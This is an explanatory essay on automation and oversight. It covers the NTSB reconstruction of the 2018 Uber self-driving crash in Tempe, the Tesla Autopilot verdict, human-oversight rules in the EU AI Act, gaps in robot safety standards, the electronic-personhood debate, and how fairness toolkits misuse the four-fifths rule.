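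### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel of the car, a modified Volvo. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

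Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and its previous positions. Two design choices contributed to the fatal crash. The software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's class, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a succession of new objects, most of them stationary or travelling along the next lane.

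| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | "Other", stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
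| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; starts a one-second wait | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
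| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

Engineers had added the one-second wait to keep the software's frequent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The wait gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not tell the driver when the wait began. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber was relying on the driver for emergency braking, but the car alerted her only a fifth of a second before impact. Bainbridge had advised against both parts of this arrangement 35 years earlier.

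The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed. Uber and Volvo had fixed both the radar and braking conflicts by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash.

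### The driver and the company

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. But according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat.

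The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time. It called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is plausible. The show began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the half-hour limit on vigilance does not explain her distraction. Trust built up over many trips is a better explanation, since she had already completed the 11.2-mile loop 73 times, more than 800 miles, with the software driving. She still chose to watch a show, and the research does not imply that every driver would have done so.

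Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of its test drivers breaking the rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It caught them on video from driver-facing cameras, but managers seldom watched the footage unless someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

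About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had noted unusual events on a laptop, and a tablet now made that task simple enough for the driver. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Uber's lone driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to the driver using a phone.

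Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled those duties without experience in safety management. The unit had no programme for managing fatigue and rarely enforced its drug-testing policy. The NTSB treated these gaps as signs of a poor safety culture, though it did not find that fatigue or drugs had affected Vasquez. Nobody at Uber was responsible for assessing what would happen if the software, the emergency braking and the driver all failed at once.

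### Who answered for the crash

The local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, so the decision on whether to charge the company went to another county's prosecutor, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a letter of 4 March. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer said something like this was bound to happen because Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

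The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a paper first presented in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argued, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled an aircraft they rarely flew by hand at cruising altitude. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them short of practice.

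The Tempe crash fits Elish's description of who takes the blame, at least in criminal law, but it fits less well with her premise that the operator had little control. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive driver would not have needed to. Vasquez also knew that Uber prohibited phones. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency as contributing factors, which seems fairer than blaming either party alone. Uber did face some consequences, as it quickly settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its test cars from Arizona.

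US law also limits what civil courts can learn from accident investigators. The NTSB does not assign blame, and a statute bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This separation helps keep investigations from turning into trials. But if Herzberg's family had gone to court, they would have had to prove Uber's failings without using the most thorough account of them.

### Human oversight as a legal requirement

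Lawmakers worried about automated decisions often require a person to supervise them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people generally cannot do the supervision expected of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human signature provides reassurance and someone to blame. For example, an official might have to decide whether to approve each of a computer's recommendations to stop a person's benefits. If the official has three minutes per case and the computer is usually right, the official will soon approve its recommendations out of habit.

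Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works before relying on it. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, whereas it now usually falls on whoever claims that the human check is inadequate. A sceptic could reply that an imperfect check is better than none, and that officials do sometimes overrule computers for good reasons, but Green does not propose to remove people from these decisions. A more practical difficulty is that a small agency may be unable to afford an experiment on its own staff.

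Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, credit, policing and education. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of "automation bias", a term from the research that the article describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

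Article 14 names automation bias, which shows that the knowledge reached the people who drafted the law, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, instructions do not prevent automation bias, so a company that warned its staff about it could satisfy part of the article without much changing how they work. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check may help if the two people work independently, but it may not if they confer, because automation bias also affects teams. The stronger parts of the article change the system itself, for instance by making it easy to stop.

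The Act originally applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements until as late as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether a company must already comply therefore depends on that amendment as well as the 2024 Act.

### The Tesla verdict

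Courts can also decide what a manufacturer owes to people whom an inattentive driver might hurt. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's constant supervision. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

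On 1 August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, assigning it a third of the responsibility and the rest to the driver, McGee (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*, 2025). Tesla had argued that McGee alone was at fault, in part because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed and had done too little to keep them attentive. The jury accepted that a manufacturer could be liable for making a driver's inattention more dangerous even if the driver was mostly to blame.

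Later that month, Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). The request failed, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, lists the appeal as pending. On 9 July 2026, the Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) each filed a brief supporting Tesla. The Chamber's brief opposed what it called a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

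Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to cancel the judgment, or at least to cut the $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant, to three times the compensation. Tesla's share of the compensation is about $43 million, so the cut would leave about $129 million in punitive damages. Until the court rules, the verdict is evidence of what persuaded one jury, and other manufacturers cannot treat it as a settled rule about driver monitoring.

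### Did the designers know?

Developers did not simply ignore human factors research. Bainbridge published in *Automatica*, a journal for control engineers, so the knowledge was already in an engineering literature. Uber's rules show that somebody there expected drivers' attention to lapse. Drivers had to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which Uber said was meant to promote vigilance. They practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The company also banned phones and installed cameras.

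Uber's rule on breaks also suggests that it underestimated the problem, since it required one only after four and a half hours of driving. That limit might suit someone who is steering and braking, but it is nine times the half hour Bainbridge gave for watching an uneventful display. A road is more eventful than a gauge, so the half-hour figure does not apply exactly. After the crash, Uber shortened the limit to two hours and, according to Streetsblog USA, admitted that it had underestimated how hard the drivers' task was.

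Tesla received a more direct warning in 2017. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida the year before, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in February 2020 that the other five had replied but Tesla had not. At the time of the Key Largo crash, Tesla did monitor drivers, by sensing whether they applied force to the steering wheel. It evidently considered this sufficient, although a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

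The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, let companies testing automated cars decide whether to monitor the driver. Its guidance "encouraged" them to consider whether monitoring was reasonable and appropriate. NHTSA also invited developers to submit safety assessments, but did not evaluate the ones it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and check whether each developer had adequate safeguards.

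The main barrier was therefore incentive. A second person in each car would have doubled the staff needed per car, and reviewing video took time and was nobody's specific job at Uber. Fit was a smaller barrier. A car company could not tell from research on gauges exactly how long a driver could stay alert, but the research gave it ample reason to find out.

Uber changed its practice only after a death, three years after it founded its self-driving unit in 2015. Those three years are a fairer measure of the company's delay in acting on the knowledge than the 35 years between Bainbridge's paper and the change.

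### Does monitoring the driver help?

Bainbridge mentioned a 1981 suggestion that computers could monitor operators by tracking their eye movements to check that they were looking at the right instruments. When Uber resumed testing its self-driving cars in December 2018, it put two people in each car and added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said that these measures began to address the failures of oversight. But Uber had also restricted its cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so no one could tell from its later record how much the camera helped.

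Evidence from ordinary drivers is mixed. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. They quickly learned to respond to the car's attention reminders before the warnings escalated, which a driver can do by nudging the steering wheel without watching the road. The institute concluded that reminders change behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to make drivers more attentive.

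Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, because crashes had continued. Some crashes would occur even with good checks, so their continuation does not prove that the new ones had no effect. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare serious crashes per mile in similar cars on similar roads, with and without a given monitoring system. Manufacturers hold most of the data for that comparison.

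## Robot law and robot builders

A company that tests self-driving cars knows it has to deal with vehicle law, but the maker of a new kind of robot may not know which rules apply. *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) gives the example of a robot that feeds people, which combines a robotic wheelchair, an industrial arm and a feeding function. Existing rules cover wheelchairs and industrial arms, but not a machine that is both.

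A European start-up building this robot would encounter EU directives, EU regulations and standards. Directives set out what member states' national laws must achieve, while regulations apply to companies directly. Standards are usually voluntary, but once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements, so companies have a good reason to work from standards. ISO, the international standards body, charges 204 Swiss francs for its standard on personal care robots, and a company may have to buy several standards to find out which ones apply.

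Knowledge also passes poorly from engineers to the people who write the rules. Suppose the start-up learns in trials that a patient's tremor can set off the arm. The engineers will probably change the design and record the problem in their hazard log. If the robot is a medical device, they must report serious incidents to the authorities. But nobody routinely asks them whether the rules made sense for their machine, or which hazards the rules left out.

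### What LIAISON asked

In 2021 LIAISON, a project at Leiden University's centre for law and digital technologies, tried to create this channel. Its premise was that developers discover gaps and contradictions in the rules while trying to comply with them, and that regulators could use this knowledge. The project built on the COVR Toolkit, an EU-funded website that helps developers find safety rules for robots that work close to people. LIAISON concentrated on three standards, which cover personal care, rehabilitation and agricultural robots.

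Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *D1.2 Report on usefulness of LIAISON*, combined an online survey with live polls at workshops. They could not say how many people took part in total, but the questions for which they gave a count had between 10 and 33 respondents. They also held three formal meetings with representatives of standards organisations and the Commission, and consulted two European networks for healthcare and agricultural robotics.

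Of 26 people who described their experience with standards, 45% said their robot did not fit the standard's category, and 40% did not know whether it was a medical device. Of 27 respondents asked whether robot developers had any link to the people who write policy and standards, 28% saw none, and 66% saw one that was too complex, not open enough or limited to standards organisations. These figures are approximate, since 28% of 27 is not a whole number of people. People who answer a survey about confusing rules are also probably more confused or annoyed than the average developer, so the answers are good evidence that the problem exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

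### The personal care standard

The standard ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants, robots that carry people, and physical assistants such as exoskeletons, which are powered frames that a person wears. It excludes medical devices.

Developers told LIAISON that the standard's language was clear but that they wanted more concrete examples. They had more trouble working out whether the standard applied to them, because it does not define personal care. One respondent, who made exoskeletons, did not know whether she also had to follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The same exoskeleton might help a warehouse worker lift boxes and a stroke patient learn to walk. Under the regulation, a device with both medical and non-medical purposes must meet both sets of requirements.

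The standard also requires that a robot's wrong decisions do not cause "an unacceptable risk of harm", but it gives no criteria for what is acceptable. A lawyer may be comfortable with this phrase because courts regularly decide what was reasonable after an accident, but an engineer needs a limit to test against beforehand. Participants also wanted the standard to cover children, elderly people and pregnant women separately, because their bodies and reactions differ. This would have been hard to do well in 2014 because, according to the standard, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury.

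Drukarch and colleagues argue that a developer who picks the wrong category may install the wrong safeguards and put users at risk. This is plausible, but they describe no case in which such a mistake injured anyone.

LIAISON proposed a repeating process to collect such complaints. Developers would look up the rules in the toolkit and report where they did not fit their robot. The reports would go into a shared repository, at the time a Google spreadsheet, which standard-makers and legislators would consult when deciding whether to change or reinterpret a rule. The toolkit would then display the new version for developers to test again.

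The weak point was that few developers answered the surveys, as the policymakers had predicted. The researchers concluded that people were busy and saw no value in filling them in. A developer who reports a bad rule does unpaid work now for a benefit that may arrive years later and will help competitors just as much. *D2.4 Policy brief for standard and policy makers* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) recommended group discussions instead. These would be more pleasant, but somebody would still have to pay for the developers' time.

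### Did the standard-makers listen?

A member of the ISO working group revising the standard told LIAISON that cooperation could be very useful. The project's publications record this interest but no resulting change. Drukarch and colleagues complained that a "2020 revised standard" had done nothing about specific groups of users, but ISO had only reviewed the 2014 text that year and confirmed it unchanged.

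ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the draft of a second edition, went out for comment in 2024. It adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, treats wearable robots much more fully, and no longer covers robots that carry people. According to the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the standard still excludes medical devices but applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope. This should help the exoskeleton maker, though she would still have to check the medical rules.

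Several of these changes match what LIAISON's participants wanted, but the foreword does not mention the project, and the committee had another source of complaints. In *Robotics*, a notice about the revision, the British standards body BSI acknowledges that the first edition did not sufficiently address the requirements of particular types of robot, and that some of its requirements did not reflect what robot parts on the market could do. BSI promises to use the experience of manufacturers who had taken robots through certification.

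Some developers' knowledge therefore reached the standard-makers, probably without LIAISON's help. But this channel favours companies that completed certification. A start-up that gave up on certification, or whose robot fitted no category, would have had no such experience to contribute, and LIAISON was trying to reach developers like these.

Fosch-Villaronga published a paper on the standard's "confusing categories" in 2016. In June 2026 ISO still listed the final draft of the new edition as awaiting approval, so the delay was at least ten years. Some slowness is deliberate. When LIAISON asked 15 people whether the normal five years between reviews was too long, nine said no. Workshop participants argued that experience takes time to gather, that one odd case is a poor reason to change a rule, and that frequent changes would make standards less dependable.

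### Robots in court

LIAISON's researchers believed that law lags behind robotics. In Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014), the Italian law scholar Andrea Bertolini disagreed, arguing that existing law covers any machine from the moment it exists because a judge has to decide whatever dispute arises. In Bertolini's example, if the first person to use a time machine failed to return, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors.

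American case law supports him. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and a team of assistants found hundreds of disputes that involved robots. Calo's summary of the study, *What the past of robotics law says about its future* (Robohub, 2016), includes cases from as early as 1958, when a customs court had to decide whether an imported toy robot counted as a doll. In many cases the robot made no difference to the law. For example, after a robotic lawnmower injured a cameraman on a film set, the legal issue was much the same as if a stage light had fallen on him.

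The robots did affect the outcome of a 1987 Maryland case. The state taxed food sold "where there is furnished a performance". At Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, life-size mechanical puppets danced and sang while families ate pizza, and the state's tax office argued that this was a performance. After discussing the word's meaning at length, the court concluded that a performance needs some spontaneity, which a pre-programmed robot cannot show, so the restaurants did not owe the tax.

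This was a sensible description of puppets that repeated a fixed routine, but it would be a poor description of a robot controlled by a machine learning model, which can behave in ways its developers neither chose nor foresaw. Decades of precedent are useful to robot builders, but they also preserve what judges once believed about robots. If a lawyer cited this case today to show that robots only do what they are programmed to do, a judge without technical advice might accept the argument.

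Bertolini and the LIAISON researchers are both right, but about different stages. A court will always produce an answer after an accident, but the exoskeleton maker needs one before she builds anything. She can't learn how much force a knee joint can safely take from a judgment about singing puppets.

### The dispute over electronic personality

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider new liability rules for robots. Its resolution listed several options to study, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial option was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

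The Parliament was worried that people injured by robots might go uncompensated. To win compensation, an injured person usually has to trace the harm to someone's fault or to a defect in a product. If a robot had learned its behaviour after leaving the factory, the manufacturer, the owner and the programmer might each show that they could not have foreseen that behaviour. Supporters compared the proposed status to that of a company, which can own money and be sued even though it has no feelings. Bertolini had suggested something similar for robot companions in 2014, while insisting that robots were products and not beings with rights.

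In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They wrote that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, misunderstood their unpredictability and ability to learn, and formed its picture of them from science fiction and sensational news. They also rejected each legal model for the new status. If robots were persons as humans are, they might acquire rights to dignity or citizenship. People direct a company, and a trust also ultimately depends on a human, so neither was a suitable model for a robot that was supposed to answer for itself. One signatory, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, thought manufacturers would use the status to escape responsibility.

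Part of this quarrel came from a meaning barrier. To a company lawyer, a "person" is anything that can own property and be sued, but most other people take the word as a claim about what robots are. A better word would not have ended the dispute, because the letter also rejected giving robots the kind of personhood that companies have. A robot has no money until someone provides it, so a victim's compensation would depend entirely on the insurance or fund behind the robot. Legislators can require insurance without making the robot a person. If they also capped the manufacturer's liability at the size of the fund, the manufacturer would have less reason to design out hazards.

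The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In October 2020 the Parliament itself stated, in a resolution on liability for AI, that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU instead addressed the original worry through its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

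Engineers' objections reached lawmakers about 14 months after the resolution, which was quick compared with the revision of ISO 13482. The letter may not have been decisive, since many of its signatories were lawyers and a Commission expert group also advised against the idea in 2019. The engineers also had an easier task than LIAISON's developers, because they were opposing a single, widely publicised proposal and needed only a few minutes to sign a letter.

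### Three attempts at a bridge

Bertolini's project, RoboLaw, was an EU-funded attempt to put engineers and lawyers in the same team. The team chose not to define "robot" and wrote separate guidelines for driverless vehicles, prostheses, surgical robots and robot companions. Each chapter began with engineers explaining how the machine worked, followed by ethical and legal analysis and then recommendations that a legislator could use. The team selected machines partly based on what its engineers knew, so it left out drones.

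RoboLaw produced a good method and some specific advice. For example, Robohub reports that RoboLaw criticized a single EU directive on medical devices for covering everything from surgical gloves to exoskeletons, and called for narrower standards. Seven years later, LIAISON met a developer who still could not tell which rules applied to her exoskeletons. Legislators had had access to the advice throughout, so access was not the main obstacle.

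We Robot, an annual conference that began at the University of Miami in 2012, brings together lawyers, engineers and social scientists. A discussant usually presents each paper in place of its author, so at least one other person has to understand it well enough to explain it. Elish presented "moral crumple zones" there before the Tempe crash, which became an obvious case for scholars to apply the concept to. The conference has given researchers a shared vocabulary, but it is hard to identify a robot that is safer as a result.

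Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at Miami, have worked on a narrower problem, the difficulty of proving a claim against the maker of an automated car. If a human driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist only needs to show that a careful driver would have stopped. If an automated car does the same, the cyclist may have to prove that the manufacturer's software was defective, which can require expensive experts to examine its code and design. For a broken wrist, the experts could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

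In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen and Koopman proposed that legislatures create the legal category of a "computer driver". A court would judge the car's behaviour by the standard it applies to human drivers, and if the car drove negligently, the manufacturer would pay. This keeps responsibility with a company that has money and can change the design, which is the opposite of what electronic personality would do, although the terms sound similar.

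Koopman and Widen do not accept a low average crash rate as an excuse for negligent driving by a self-driving car. The law already treats people this way, since a driver with 30 years of safe driving is still liable for running a red light. Manufacturers can object that their cars may crash less often than human drivers overall, and that punishing individual mistakes could delay a technology that saves lives.

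Their attempt came closest of the three to a rule that a legislature could enact. Koopman also argued for stronger oversight when he testified to Congress in 2023. But accident liability in the United States is mostly state law, so advocates would have to persuade state legislatures one at a time, against companies with a strong interest in the outcome.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It addresses several gaps that LIAISON's participants found in robot standards. Manufacturers must protect safety functions against tampering through a network connection, and must consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. If a machine relies on self-evolving ML for a safety function, such as detecting a person in its path, an independent body has to assess it before sale.

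The draft of ISO 13482 includes an annex that matches its clauses to the regulation's requirements, and its foreword says that the Commission had asked for the standard. Legislators therefore have a regular way to tell standard-makers what they need. Developers still have no such way unless they can afford to sit on committees.

Choosing a standard has not become much easier either. An online shop's summary of the draft lists vacuuming robots and lawnmowers among its uses, although the scope in ISO's European version excludes those that other standards cover. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, might reduce the overlap, but it was only a working draft in April 2026. The last revision of the industrial robot standard took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements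 more explicit* (2025), so the new standard could take a while too.

Manufacturers have started to sell humanoid robots. An industry federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 and named safety standards as one of the obstacles to wider use (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity and standards.

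Even some physical hazards do not fit older rules. Cutting the power is a reasonable way to stop an industrial arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over and may land on the person who pressed the emergency stop.

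## The four-fifths rule in fairness software

The developers LIAISON surveyed often could not tell which rules applied to their robots. Developers of fairness software, which compares a model's decisions across groups such as men and women, easily found a rule to use. They took the four-fifths rule from US employment law but left out most of the law around it. Many of their programs report a number called "disparate impact", which a user could mistake for a legal verdict. This is a meaning barrier, because lawyers use the same term for a much broader concept.

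### What a plaintiff has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs in which neither was significantly related to performance. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled that the lack of intent did not excuse the company. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

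The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. Suppose a parcel company uses an ML model to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, and a woman it rejected sues. She must first present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if the company offers no answer. To do that, she has to show that the model itself causes the company to select women at a lower rate than men.

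Even this step involves legal judgement, because the two sides may disagree about whom to count. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. A statistician could compare them with the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

The burden then shifts to the company, which must show that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the job consists of lifting heavy boxes and the model predicts who can lift them, the company may win despite a large gap between men and women. But the woman can still win at the third step by showing that the company refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, such as a short practical test. Comparing selection rates cannot settle the second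 or third step.

### A rule of thumb for enforcement agencies

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to replace two differing sets of guidelines. The four-fifths rule is in one paragraph of the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact.

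The rule helps agencies decide which employers to examine more closely. According to Watkins and colleagues, regulators with limited resources use it out of court, while judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a gap. An example with two invented employers shows how much the two approaches can differ.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
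|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | Fails | 0.95 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Passes | 7.1 |

The last column gives z, the gap between the two rates divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap to expect from chance. At the small employer, 21 of 40 applicants succeeded, a pooled rate of 0.525. The standard error is √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/20 + 1/20)), or about 0.158, and the gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. That makes z 0.95, well below the 1.96 at which statisticians usually call a gap significant. If the employer had chosen one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the employer would have passed. An employer that gave each of these 40 applicants the same 50% chance would fail the rule about 46% of the time.

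The large employer passes the four-fifths rule, although its women applicants received 500 fewer jobs than the men. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large (z = 7).

The agencies anticipated both problems. The same paragraph allows them to treat a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and to disregard a larger one if it is based on small numbers and is not significant. Critics still disliked the threshold, which the legal scholar Elaine Shoben called "ill-conceived" in 1978. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a review that quotes her, overlooks the exceptions, as the programmers did, and wrongly states that this part of the guidelines does not discuss statistical significance.

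### From evidence to definition

In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, turned the rule into a formula in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. It applies to any dataset with a yes-or-no decision and two groups. The dataset "has disparate impact" if

selection rate of the minority ÷ selection rate of the majority ≤ 0.8.

Watkins and colleagues traced the changes that turned the guidelines into this formula. The most serious was to treat the four-fifths rule as a definition of disparate impact, when the guidelines treat it as evidence. This removed the agencies' discretion, the exceptions, the employer's defence and the search for alternatives.

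The formula also covers decisions outside employment, where the result can depend on which outcome the analyst counts as favourable. If a bank approves 95% of men and 90% of women for a loan, the ratio of approval rates is 0.95, but women are twice as likely as men to be refused (10% against 5%).

The formula also changed the rule by comparing only two groups, with the majority as the reference. Suppose an employer selects 40% of applicants from the majority, 60% from one minority and 35% from a second minority of the same size as the first. Under the guidelines, an investigator would compare each group's rate with the highest, 60%, and find ratios of 0.67 for the majority and 0.58 for the second minority. Under the formula, an analyst who combined the minorities would divide their joint rate of 47.5% by 40%, get 1.19, and find no disparate impact.

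The formula also assumes that the people in the dataset are the relevant population, so the Brooklyn question is decided without anyone considering it. A dataset of applicants leaves out people the employer discouraged from applying.

Some of this is easy to fix. Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate and reporting the lowest result. But they still want computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact", because even the improved formula leaves out the same parts of the law.

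### Seven toolkits and three predicted harms

In February 2022 Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness products. Six suggested a threshold of 80%.

| Toolkit | Name for the ratio | Suggests 80%? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | Selection rate ratio | No | 391,898 |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | 178,736 |
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes | 83,750 |
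| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 4/5 test | Yes | 21,159 |
| Einstein (Salesforce) | Disparate impact | Yes | No count |
| Mortgage Fairness Monitor (Fairplay) | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | No count |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | No count |

Several fairness tools had extended the rule well beyond hiring. IBM's tutorial applied it to medical spending, and Fairplay's product applied it to mortgages. Aequitas also used a band from 0.8 to 1.25 for other measures, such as the false positive rate, and told users that a model within the band would "pass". Audit-AI's documentation wrongly called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

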